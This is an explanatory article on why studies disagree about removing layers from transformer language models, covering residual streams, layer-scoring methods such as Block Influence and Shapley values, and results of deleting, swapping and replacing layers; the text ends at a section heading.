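# Why studies disagree about whether transformer layers are redundant

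## What a transformer layer does, and the conflicting findings

Large language models produce text one piece at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of layers. A small model may have 12 layers and a large one 96 or more. Researchers have spent several years removing layers from trained models to see what happens. They do this partly to save money, since every layer takes computing time and memory whenever the model runs, and partly to learn what so many layers are for.

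In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed close to half the layers of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, before its score on a standard multiple-choice exam dropped sharply. However, in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that removing just one or two layers from smaller models severely impaired long mathematical reasoning. Both findings can be right, but understanding how requires knowing something about what a layer does.

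### From text to vectors and back

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the next step as looking up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of d numbers (512 in the original transformer, far more in current models). The model also needs information about the order of the tokens, so some models add a second vector that encodes position, while others build position into later steps.

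Each token's vector then passes through the layers in order. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer, also called a transformer block, has two parts. The attention sub-layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sub-layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

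Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the arithmetic in a compact form. With x_l for the residual stream as it enters layer l, it comes to this:

a_l = Attention_l(Norm(x_l))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(x_l + a_l))

x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. In pre-norm, the most common arrangement today, it rescales only the copy of the residual stream that enters each sub-layer. The stream itself is not rescaled, so its magnitude can grow as layers add to it.

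After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To generate text, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again.

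Two common measures of damage use these probabilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a real text. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss, where the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's, so it doesn't need a real text to check against. If p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and q is the altered model's, KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

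### Why a model still runs with a layer missing

Writing f_l(x_l) for everything that layer l adds, the three lines above shrink to one:

x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Gromov and colleagues apply this equation repeatedly, from the embedding x_0 to the output of the last of L layers, and get a sum:

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

The final vector is the embedding plus one contribution from each layer, so deleting a layer removes one term from the sum. The remaining layers can still run, because every vector in the stream has the same length d and any layer can accept any other layer's output. The stream also carries x_l forward whatever the layer does. If each layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, the layer after a deleted one would receive a quite different kind of vector from the one it was trained on.

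The sum makes deletion look more harmless than it is, since the terms depend on one another. Take a model with three layers. Intact, it computes

x_3 = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)

and without its middle layer it computes

x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_2(x_1).

Removing the middle layer removes its term and also changes the last one. During training, the last layer always received x_2, which includes the middle layer's contribution, but now it receives x_1. In a model with 32 or 80 layers, this mismatch affects every layer above the removed one. If each f depended only on the original embedding x_0, the terms would be independent, and removing one of eighty might barely change the output.

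Gromov and colleagues expected such a mismatch to be very damaging in general. They tried it anyway because the stream might change only slowly from layer to layer after the first few, in which case x_1 and x_2 would be nearly the same vector and the next layer's input would barely change. They also expected deep layers to be safer to delete than shallow ones, since fewer later layers would be affected by the error. Their experiments on Llama-2 supported this, except for the last layer. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a pre-norm model, where removing a single layer beyond the first raised perplexity more the deeper that layer was. Slow change therefore helps explain why a model can still work after a deletion, but it does not settle which layers can be deleted.

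### One set of results, two verdicts

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the other paper that began the dispute, reports conflicting results in a single table. Men, Xu and colleagues ranked layers by Block Influence, a score of how much a layer changes the direction of its input, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. They computed the score on calibration data, a small sample of text used only to rank layers before removal, which they took from a collection of books. They then tested the shortened models on 13 benchmarks without retraining them.

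Of those benchmarks, MMLU and XSum matter most here. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so random guessing gets about 25%. In XSum, the model writes a one-sentence summary of an article.

| Model | Layers deleted | MMLU before → after | XSum before → after | Share of 13-test average retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9 | 45.39 → 43.96 | 19.40 → 0.67 | 86.31% |
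| Llama-2-13B | 10 | 55.00 → 54.69 | 23.45 → 17.59 | 91.64% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 9 | 53.87 → 45.77 | 20.82 → 0.04 | 85.10% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 10 | 59.50 → 52.11 | 25.02 → 15.14 | 87.35% |

(The paper's introduction puts the shortened Llama-2-13B at 52.2 on MMLU; the figure above is the one in its results table.)

A pruning ratio can be the share of layers removed or the share of parameters removed. Men and colleagues remove nine of 32 layers from Llama-2-7B (28.1%) and ten of 40 from Llama-2-13B (25%), but list ratios of 27.1% and 24.6%. Their ratios appear to be shares of the model's parameters, which also include the embeddings. The difference is small, but it is worth checking which share a paper reports before comparing ratios.

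The nine layers removed from Llama-2-7B look redundant on MMLU but indispensable on XSum. The model retains 86% of its average score, which also makes the layers look largely redundant. But all 13 tests count equally, so even a fall to zero on XSum could lower the original average of 47.78 by only about 1.5 points. On some of the other tests, the intact model was already scoring near chance: 32.99 on CMNLI, which has three possible answers, and 50.00 on WSC, which has two. If the model still guesses on these tests after the deletion, it counts as having retained its full performance.

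Men and colleagues acknowledge that deleting layers hurts generative tasks more than multiple-choice ones, and they suspect that errors accumulate as a model writes. Accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on some tests that require no writing. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, dropped from 71.26 to 53.02. In a separate run on a copy of Llama-2-7B stored at lower numerical precision, deleting nine layers made next-token predictions much worse, raising perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, while the MMLU score stayed at about 43.

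They also suggest that larger models withstand pruning better, and the 13B rows are consistent with this. The larger Llama-2 model lost a slightly smaller share of its parameters than the smaller one, which could explain why it held up better. But the larger Baichuan2 model lost a larger share than its smaller counterpart (24.7% against 24.2%) and still kept most of its XSum score. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a rule about size.

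Gromov and colleagues found the same split. The MMLU scores of their Llama-2 models stayed nearly flat until 45% to 55% of the layers were removed. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model must work through in writing, Llama-2-70B got worse with any deletion. So the two papers cited for the claim that layers are redundant also contained much of the evidence against it. Csordás and colleagues describe a broader tension. Models tolerate skipped and swapped layers surprisingly well, yet researchers who study their inner workings keep finding mechanisms that span several layers.

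### Four meanings of "redundant"

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "redundant" to mean different things. They have called a layer redundant because it changes its input little, because the model still scores well without it, because another layer can do its work, or because a shallower model can be trained to match the original. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

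A small change to a layer's input is the easiest sign of redundancy to measure, but the furthest from anything a user would notice. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and stood at (10, 0), and a layer added (0, 1). The cosine similarity between input and output would be 0.995, so the layer would appear to do almost nothing. But if the next layer's weights used only the second number, the next layer would depend entirely on that small addition. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, also distinguishes similar representations from redundant function.

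Pre-norm also produces some of this similarity, even without training. Men and colleagues show that in a model with random weights, the residual stream keeps growing while each layer's contribution stays roughly the same size, so later layers change the stream's direction less.

Good scores after deletion are closer to what most people mean by redundancy, but they always depend on the test used. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a layer as redundant for a given objective and dataset if it belongs to the set of layers whose removal does the least damage. The paper contrasts this with the view that redundancy is a fixed property of the trained model, in which case the same layers would be removable whatever the objective and dataset. On three models of about eight billion parameters, changing the objective and data together changed which layers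 were identified as removable.

Testing whether one layer can do another's work requires a different experiment. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) copied one layer's weights into another layer's place and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. In GPT-2-Medium, an older model with 24 layers numbered from 0 to 23, layers 4 to 8 could replace one another with little effect on the predictions. The divergence was 0.036 for layers 4 and 5, compared with 2.60 for layers 0 and 1. The altered model still has 24 layers, with one set of weights running twice, so a low divergence suggests that layers could share weights but doesn't show that the model needs fewer steps. Conversely, a layer that adds almost nothing is safe to delete, but replacing it with a neighbour that changes its input more could make the predictions much worse.

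The claim about training a shallower model is about what a given depth can achieve after further training, and it doesn't settle what the original layers did. If such a model matched the original, the missing layers might have been doing nothing, or the remaining ones might have learned to do their work. Attempts so far have had mixed success. Men and colleagues replaced the nine layers of Llama-2-7B with small MLPs and retrained, which raised the XSum score only from 0.67 to 4.89. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, further fine-tuned a public Llama-3.1 model that had had half its layers removed and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. It kept about half of the baseline score on GSM8K.

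### The choices behind each result

Men et al. and Wang et al. used the same ranking score and the same kind of deletion, yet their papers give opposite impressions of how safe it is to remove layers. Any experiment of this type involves six choices, and the table shows how three groups made them.

| Choice | Men and colleagues | Gromov and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that picks the layers | Block Influence | Angle between the input and output of a whole block of layers | Block Influence; also deepest-first and similarity-based merging |
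| Operation | Deletion | Deletion of one unbroken block | Deletion, or merging of neighbours |
| Number changed at once | 9 or 10 in the main comparison | From a few to more than half | 1 to 3 in the main reasoning tests |
| Outcome | 13 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice | MMLU, yes/no questions and next-token loss, then GSM8K and HellaSwag | Long reasoning on maths and science problems, with MMLU for contrast |
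| Model | Llama-2 and Baichuan2, 7B and 13B | Four model families, 2.7B to 70B | Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, both reasoning models |
| Training afterwards | None in the main comparison | None, or a short fine-tuning on web text | None, then fine-tuning on up to 10,000 reasoning examples |

The studies by Men and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues differ in the model, the number of layers and the outcome measured, so comparing their headline results cannot show which of these caused the disagreement. Comparisons within one study are more useful. When Wang and colleagues deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually while its results on competition mathematics collapsed. The model and the deleted layers were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the difference between the tests.

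Kim and colleagues point out that the damage from removing two groups of layers together generally differs from the sum of the damage from removing each alone, because the first removal changes what the remaining layers receive. A ranking made by testing layers one at a time may therefore be misleading when nine are removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports that the layers that mattered most in deletion tests varied with the task, the measure and the model family.

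## Scores used to choose which layers to remove

There are about 28 million ways to remove nine layers from a 32-layer model, far too many to test. Researchers therefore score each layer and delete the lowest-scoring ones. Some scores measure how much a layer changes the residual stream. Others measure how much worse the model's output becomes without the layer, which usually takes far longer because the model has to run again for every layer tested.

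### Scores that measure change in the residual stream

Block Influence, which Men and colleagues introduced, is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output, averaged over the tokens in the calibration data:

BI_l = 1 − average of (x_l · x_{l+1}) / (‖x_l‖ ‖x_{l+1}‖)

The dot product x_l · x_{l+1} multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of a vector. The ratio is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a low score means that the layer barely changed the stream's direction. The calibration text needs no labels, and scoring every layer takes only one pass of each text through the model.

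Men and colleagues also ranked layers by how much each layer adds relative to the size of its output, which worked nearly as well as Block Influence. Deleting the deepest layers first did well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity.

Gromov and colleagues measured the angle across a whole block of n layers, from the input of layer l to the input of layer l+n:

d(l, n) = (1/π) × arccos[ (x_l · x_{l+n}) / (‖x_l‖ ‖x_{l+n}‖) ]

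The arccos function turns the cosine similarity into an angle, and dividing by π puts it on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). They used only the last token of each text, because it is the only one whose vector depends on the whole text, and averaged the distance over many texts. To remove n layers, they computed d for every possible starting layer, chose the start l* with the smallest d, and deleted layers l* to l*+n−1. Removing eight of 32 layers means comparing 25 blocks.

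Measuring a whole block can reveal effects that single-layer scores don't show. Suppose one layer moves the stream from (10, 0) to (10, 3) and the next moves it back. Each layer has a Block Influence of about 0.04, but the distance across the pair is zero, so deleting both doesn't change the input to the rest of the model. Small turns in the same direction can also add up to a large one, so a run of layers with low Block Influence isn't always safe to remove together.

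### Scores that measure damage to the output

Gradient scores estimate the damage without removing anything. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the model's loss L changes as a weight w changes. Setting the weight to zero should therefore change the loss by roughly w × ∂L/∂w, ignoring the sign. Researchers call this a Taylor score, after the Taylor series, of which this product is the first term. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, added up the estimates for all the weights in a layer:

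Taylor_l = sum of |w × ∂L/∂w| over every weight w in layer l

This takes a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradients. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, but deleting a layer from a 7-billion-parameter model sets around 200 million weights to zero at once. Kim, Kim and colleagues found that early layers received low importance scores even though removing them severely hurt performance, so they manually excluded the first four and last two layers from removal. *LLM-Pruner* (2023), which scored smaller parts of a model in the same way, reports that adding the next term of the series gave slightly better results in most cases but needed much more computing resources.

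Researchers can also measure the damage directly. They remove one layer, record the perplexity on calibration text, and put the layer back before trying the next:

PPL_l = exp( −average of log p_{−l}(token | the tokens before it) )

Here p_{−l} is the probability from the model without layer l. Kim, Kim and colleagues computed this score with only ten samples from a collection of books. *SLEB* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2024) compared the equivalent score with cosine similarity on two models from Meta's older OPT family, and choosing layers by loss gave much lower perplexity. This is partly to be expected, because the loss score and perplexity measure almost the same thing.

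Low perplexity doesn't guarantee the best accuracy. Kim, Kim and colleagues removed a fifth of LLaMA-7B's parameters and briefly retrained it. Choosing layers by perplexity gave a perplexity of 17.7 and an average accuracy of 61.9% on seven multiple-choice tests. The gradient score, with the hand-protected layers, gave a worse perplexity of 20.2 but a better accuracy of 63.5%.

Removal tests also work on parts of a layer. Removing the last layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, although Men and colleagues had expected that layer to be fairly redundant because later layers in pre-norm models tend to change the stream's direction less. Removing only its attention sub-layer gave 7.65, while removing only its MLP gave 12.35, so most of the increase came from the MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works with the unembedding matrix to choose the next token. A single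 score for the whole layer would not show that removing the attention sub-layer barely changes perplexity on this text.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, propose using the drop in task accuracy instead:

relevance_l = 1 − max(A_{−l} − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

A is the intact model's accuracy, A_{−l} is its accuracy without layer l, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a model scores 65% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, and 45% without a certain layer. Random guessing scores 25%, so removing the layer takes the model from 40 points above chance to 20, and the layer's relevance is 0.5. A relevance of 1 means removing the layer reduces accuracy to chance, and a negative value means the model does better without the layer. The score is meaningless if the intact model's accuracy is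 no better than chance.

The costs differ greatly. Hinostroza and colleagues timed the removal of a quarter of Llama-3-8B on one GPU, averaging over four calibration sets:

| Score | Calibration data | Passes to score N layers on T texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Plain text | T forward | 9 minutes |
| Gradient | Plain text | T forward and T backward | 10.4 hours |
| Perplexity after removal | Plain text | N × T forward | 4.6 hours |
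| Accuracy after removal | Examples with known answers | N × T forward | 4.6 hours |

The gradient score took the longest to run, even though it needed fewer passes than the removal tests. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that using accuracy to choose and remove half the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two high-end GPUs, depending on the calibration set.

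### Why a small change can matter

The scores that measure change take little compute, but they can miss a small addition that a later layer depends on, as in the earlier two-number example. Adding a yes-or-no question to that example shows how much accuracy a model can lose as a result. Suppose the stream again stands at (10, 0), and a layer changes it to (10, 0.1) when the answer is yes and (10, −0.1) when it is no. In both cases the cosine similarity between input and output is 0.99995, so Block Influence is 0.00005. A later layer then answers yes if the second number is positive and no otherwise.

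With both layers, the model gets every question right. Without the first layer, the second number is always zero, so the model always answers no. If the correct answer to half the questions is yes, accuracy falls to 50%, even though almost any ranking by Block Influence would have selected this layer for removal first.

Song and colleagues suggested in 2024 that later layers can amplify a small change. Hinostroza and colleagues then proved a theorem based on this idea. For any labelled calibration set with no repeated inputs, and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that gets every example right and has a layer with a cosine score of exactly ε, lower than any other layer's. Removing that layer makes the model get every example wrong.

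The proof works by building such a model. In a simplified version with a three-number stream, every input starts at (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is A. The model answers A if the first number is larger than the second, and B otherwise. With illustrative values filled in, its three layers do the following:

| Layer | What it adds | Stream afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to the third number | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
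| 2 | 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| 3 | Ten times the first number to itself, and −10 to the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

The intact model compares 11 with 1 and correctly answers A. Without layer 2, the first number is still zero when it reaches layer 3, and ten times zero is zero. The stream ends at (0, 1, 0), so the model answers B. Replacing the tens with larger numbers can make layer 2's score arbitrarily small.

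In this construction, layer 3 amplifies the small signal from layer 2, which makes layer 2 essential. Layers 1 and 3 get high scores because they also make large changes to the third number, which has no effect on the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues think both features can arise naturally, since much of what a model computes may be irrelevant to any particular task. The theorem shows only that such models can exist, not that training produces them.

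Cosine similarity also ignores length. A layer that doubles the stream from (10, 0) to (20, 0) has a score of zero, but deleting it would make the outputs of later layers twice as large relative to the stream they are added to. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is one reason why deletion by Block Influence is so unpredictable. In the paper's tests, Llama-2-7B got worse fairly gradually as more layers were removed, whereas Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after a certain point.

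One score combines cosine similarity with the average squared size of what each layer adds to its input, using the weighting that gave the lowest perplexity. When this combination was used to remove a quarter of Llama-2-7B's layers, the model kept 91.4% of its average benchmark score, compared with 88.5% under Block Influence, which uses only cosine similarity. Some of this modest gain may come from tuning the weighting on perplexity, which Block Influence doesn't use.

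*Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) addresses amplification more directly. It keeps Men and colleagues' procedure but weights each direction of change by its average effect on the final residual stream. In the two-number example, such a score could give the second number more weight because later layers depend on it.

### How well cosine similarity predicts damage in real models

To test whether trained models behave like the constructed one, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from the open models Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and evaluated the models on ten datasets of web text, code, instructions, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important, and compared the cosine score of each of the other 28 with the change in accuracy after its removal.

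If cosine similarity were a good guide, removing layers with higher scores would cause larger drops in accuracy, giving a correlation close to −1. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low cosine score, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets and reduced the model to guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

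Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by each measure. Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and they class the error as substantial in 53.6%. The 53.6% is better evidence because it excludes near misses. Even a good score would often miss a layer's exact rank out of 28 by a place or two, and a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time.

Some of the mismatch arises because the damage from removing a layer depends on the task, while cosine scores hardly change between datasets. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems but by only 1% on a set of coding instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the maths set by about 25% and lowered it on the coding set by about 6%. No single ranking of layers could be right for both datasets, so any score that ignores the task would show some of the same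 mismatch.

Different scores also lead to different deletions. *PCC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers that two earlier methods removed from the same models. In Llama-3-8B, a perplexity-based method removed layers 9 to 12, 23, 25 and 26, while a cosine-based one removed layers 23 to 29. Only three of the seven layers appear in both lists. However, the cosine-based method always looks for a block of consecutive layers, so the difference isn't due to the score alone.

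### The HellaSwag result reconsidered

The score used to choose layers can change what researchers conclude about a model. Gromov and colleagues found that performance on HellaSwag and GSM8K, unlike MMLU, fell when any layers were removed, and they took this as a sign that deeper layers are important for reasoning. But they chose the layers by angular distance, and a different score might have picked layers whose removal did less harm.

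Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B and saw the same pattern with Gromov and colleagues' method. They then chose layers by accuracy on each task's training set, removing one layer at a time and rescoring the rest after each removal. With 22% of the layers removed this way, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75%, compared with about 79% for the intact model. GSM8K accuracy barely fell after two removals. For HellaSwag at least, the early loss did not prove that every layer is needed.

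The two studies also differed in which layers they could remove. Gromov and colleagues removed an unbroken block, while Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from anywhere in the model. When Hinostroza and colleagues used cosine similarity in this way, the drop on HellaSwag also became less abrupt. With a quarter of the model removed one layer at a time, choosing by accuracy gave 71.5% on HellaSwag and choosing by cosine similarity gave 69.5%. The difference was much larger on MMLU, at 63.0% against 44.1%, although MMLU was the test that had seemed to tolerate deletion.

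### What the accuracy score depends on

The accuracy score also has a weakness, since it depends heavily on the calibration data. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B using different calibration sets and tested the pruned models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The intact model averaged 70.0%.

| Calibration data | Layers chosen by accuracy | Layers chosen by cosine similarity |
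|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training set | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| A tenth of all eight training sets, mixed | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) only | 63.2% | About 60% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) only | 56.3% | About 60% |
| C4 (general web text) | 50.2% | 59.7% |

On C4, a set of general web text of the kind usually chosen when the model's eventual use is unknown, cosine similarity beat the accuracy score by more than nine points. The accuracy score may have done worse partly because it used very little of the text. C4 has no questions to answer, so Hinostroza and colleagues checked only whether the model correctly predicted the last token of each passage. But perplexity uses every token, and choosing layers by perplexity on C4 also did worse than cosine similarity, at 52.7%. A score that is a poor guide to individual layers can therefore still pick a better set to remove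 than a direct measurement on unsuitable data.

No single model achieved the 67.5% in the top row. Hinostroza and colleagues made a separate shortened model specialised for each benchmark. The layers they removed using PIQA were nearly redundant for that benchmark but essential for MMLU. Without them, the model scored 79.1% on PIQA, close to the original 81.3%, but its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 27.8%, barely above guessing.

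Using a task's training set also lets the labelled answers help shape the model, even though no weights change. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the shortened model scored 84.0%, slightly above the intact model's 82.0%. This is useful to someone who needs a smaller model for one job, but it is weaker evidence about what the layers do in general, because the procedure looks for layers that can be removed without hurting performance on this particular test.

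### Scoring layers together

Some newer methods compare layers with one another instead of scoring each one alone. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, compute the average cosine similarity S_ij between the inputs of every pair of layers i and j, and their method, LoRP, uses the whole table of these similarities. A layer's Block Influence is one minus the entry for that layer and the next. Gromov and colleagues' distance uses the entries for layers n apart, but computes the similarity only for the last token.

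The average similarity between pairs of layers was about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B, which suggests that similar layers are more spread out in the Qwen model. LoRP uses this average to set the number of clusters, which is two for the Llama model and four for the Qwen model. A layer's redundancy score is its average similarity to the other layers in its cluster. LoRP first removes the highest-scoring layer from each cluster. It then repeatedly removes the highest-scoring layer from the cluster whose remaining layers are most alike, until it has removed enough. It never removes the first or last layer.

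Yun and colleagues removed seven layers from each model without retraining. They averaged perplexity over three text collections and accuracy over nine multiple-choice tests:

| Model | How they chose the layers | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None removed | 8.5 | 67.8% |
| | Block Influence | 67.2 | 57.1% |
| | Perplexity after removal | 18.6 | 49.4% |
| | LoRP | 42.0 | 57.2% |
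| Qwen3-8B | None removed | 13.7 | 68.1% |
| | Block Influence | 262.7 | 51.5% |
| | Perplexity after removal | 21.1 | 54.9% |
| | LoRP | 27.9 | 56.7% |

On the Llama model, LoRP gave lower perplexity than Block Influence but almost the same accuracy. On the Qwen model, it was clearly better on both measures. Choosing layers by perplexity gave the lowest perplexity on both models but lower accuracy than LoRP.

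LoRP chose the same layers whether Yun and colleagues used 32 or 512 calibration texts, and whether the texts came from the web or Wikipedia. This stability doesn't show that the layers are unimportant, because LoRP relies on similarity and could miss a small but crucial change. Yun and colleagues based their rule for choosing the number of clusters on results from the models they tested, though the rule also picked the best number for one further model. They did not test written mathematics.

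In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead estimate each layer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of its average contribution across many combinations of layers. Testing every combination is impossible, so they measured perplexity for a sample of them and trained a small neural network to predict the rest. With nine layers removed from Llama-3-8B, their method gave a perplexity of 45 on Wikipedia text, compared with 64 for Song and colleagues' method and about 2,550 for Block Influence.

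Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, sorted layers into groups so they could test every combination of groups, about 53,000 shortened models in all. They did this with and without a simple repair, a linear map that replaces the missing layers. It was best to remove layers from separate parts of the model without the repair, but a single unbroken block with it.

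## Deleting, swapping, repeating and merging layers

Most researchers delete the layers they target. Others swap two layers, run one layer in another's place, or combine the weights of several layers into one. Each operation tests something different, so a model can perform well after one and badly after another.

The table shows the effect of each operation on two neighbouring layers. Here x is the residual stream entering the first layer, and f_1 and f_2 give what each layer adds.

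| Operation | Stream after the pair | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)) | |
| Delete layer 2 | x + f_1(x) | Whether the model can do without layer 2 |
| Swap the layers | x + f_2(x) + f_1(x + f_2(x)) | Whether their order matters |
| Replace layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 | x + f_1(x) + f_1(x + f_1(x)) | Whether layer 1 can stand in for layer 2 |
| Merge them by averaging their weights | x + f_avg(x) | Whether a midpoint between the two sets of weights still works |

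Suppose layer 1 always adds (1, 0) and layer 2 always adds (0, 1). Swapping them leaves the total at (1, 1), but replacing layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 changes it to (2, 0), and deleting layer 2 changes it to (1, 0). Now suppose both layers always add (1, 0). Replacing either with a copy of the other changes nothing, but deleting one halves the total. So layers that can be swapped can't always replace each other, and even layers that can replace each other can't always be deleted.

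### Replacement and interchange distance

Garcia turns two of these tests into distances. Let p be the original model's next-token distribution. Copying layer j's weights into layer i's place gives a new distribution, p_{i←j}, and making the two layers trade places gives p_{i↔j}. With each KL divergence averaged over a set of prompts, the distances are:

replacement distance(i, j) = the larger of KL(p ‖ p_{i←j}) and KL(p ‖ p_{j←i})

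interchange distance(i, j) = KL(p ‖ p_{i↔j})

Layer 4 may replace layer 5 better than layer 5 replaces layer 4, so Garcia tests both directions and uses the worse result. Garcia treats a replacement distance below 0.05 as strong similarity, and a distance of 0.10 or more as a sign that the layers compute meaningfully different things.

In GPT-2-Medium, the two tests agree, both giving a distance of about 0.036 for the closest layers. Of the 276 possible pairs, 98 have a replacement distance below 0.10, but every pair that includes the first or last layer is above 2. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 5.1%, from 19.19 to 20.17. Replacing it with a second run of layer 4, a close substitute, raised perplexity slightly more, to 20.45. Removing three layers chosen by interchange distance raised perplexity by 20.4%.

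The interchange and replacement tests give different results in Qwen3-8B. Garcia measured 102 pairs of layers no more than three places apart, and 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26, for example, have an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334, so they can be swapped fairly well, but at least one is a poor substitute for the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs have a replacement distance below 0.05, so most layers can replace a neighbour. In two Pythia models, the gap between the two distances grew during training.

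### Using the distances to choose deletions

Garcia uses both tests to choose which layers to delete, although neither test involves deletion. If the order of two layers makes little difference, neither depends much on the other's output, so deleting one should remove its own contribution without much disturbing the other's. Losing that contribution can still do damage. In the first example above, swapping the two layers changes nothing, but deleting one loses everything it adds. Garcia presents the link between the test results and the effect of deletion as an observed pattern, not a guarantee.

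The table shows how much perplexity rose on the same Wikipedia text, with the removed layers in brackets. Song and colleagues' method is the version that measures the damage again after each removal.

| Model | How the layers were chosen | One layer removed | Three layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Interchange distance | +2.5% (17) | +10.2% (15, 17, 20) |
| | Replacement distance | +11.2% (32) | +48.1% (28, 31, 32) |
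| | Song and colleagues' method | +2.5% (17) | +11.2% (17, 18, 19) |
| | Random pick | +6.6% (10) | +17.2% (10, 20, 25) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Interchange distance | +9.2% (25) | +40.3% (24, 25, 26) |
| | Replacement distance | +9.2% (11) | +39.1% (9, 10, 11) |
| | Song and colleagues' method | +9.2% (11) | +28.3% (10, 11, 25) |
| | Random pick | +20.2% (3) | +40.4% (14, 19, 22) |

On Qwen3-8B, choosing which layers to remove by replacement distance raised perplexity more than four times as much as choosing by interchange distance. The interchange figure, 10.2%, comes from a search limited to layers 15 to 21, where layers swap well. A version that spread its choices across the model removed layers 17, 21 and 26 and raised perplexity by 15.3%, about a third of the increase from replacement. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two distances did about equally well, and with three layers removed, both did only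 slightly better than choosing at random.

The size of the Qwen gap should be treated with caution because the runs did not remove the layers that Garcia's rule selects. The rule scores each layer by its distance to its closest match and removes the lowest-scoring layer first. For Llama, this gives layers 25 and 11, as in the table. For Qwen, the closest pair is layers 25 and 26 by interchange distance and layers 15 and 17 by replacement distance, but the interchange run removed layer 17 and the replacement run removed layer 32. If the replacement run had removed layer 17, the two methods would have tied when one layer was removed. In a smaller check on the same model, replacement distance also correlated better than interchange distance with the damage from removing single layers, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.57.

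Deleting layer 17 did the least damage, but it still lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 66.2% to 49.6%.

### Rearranging the middle of a model

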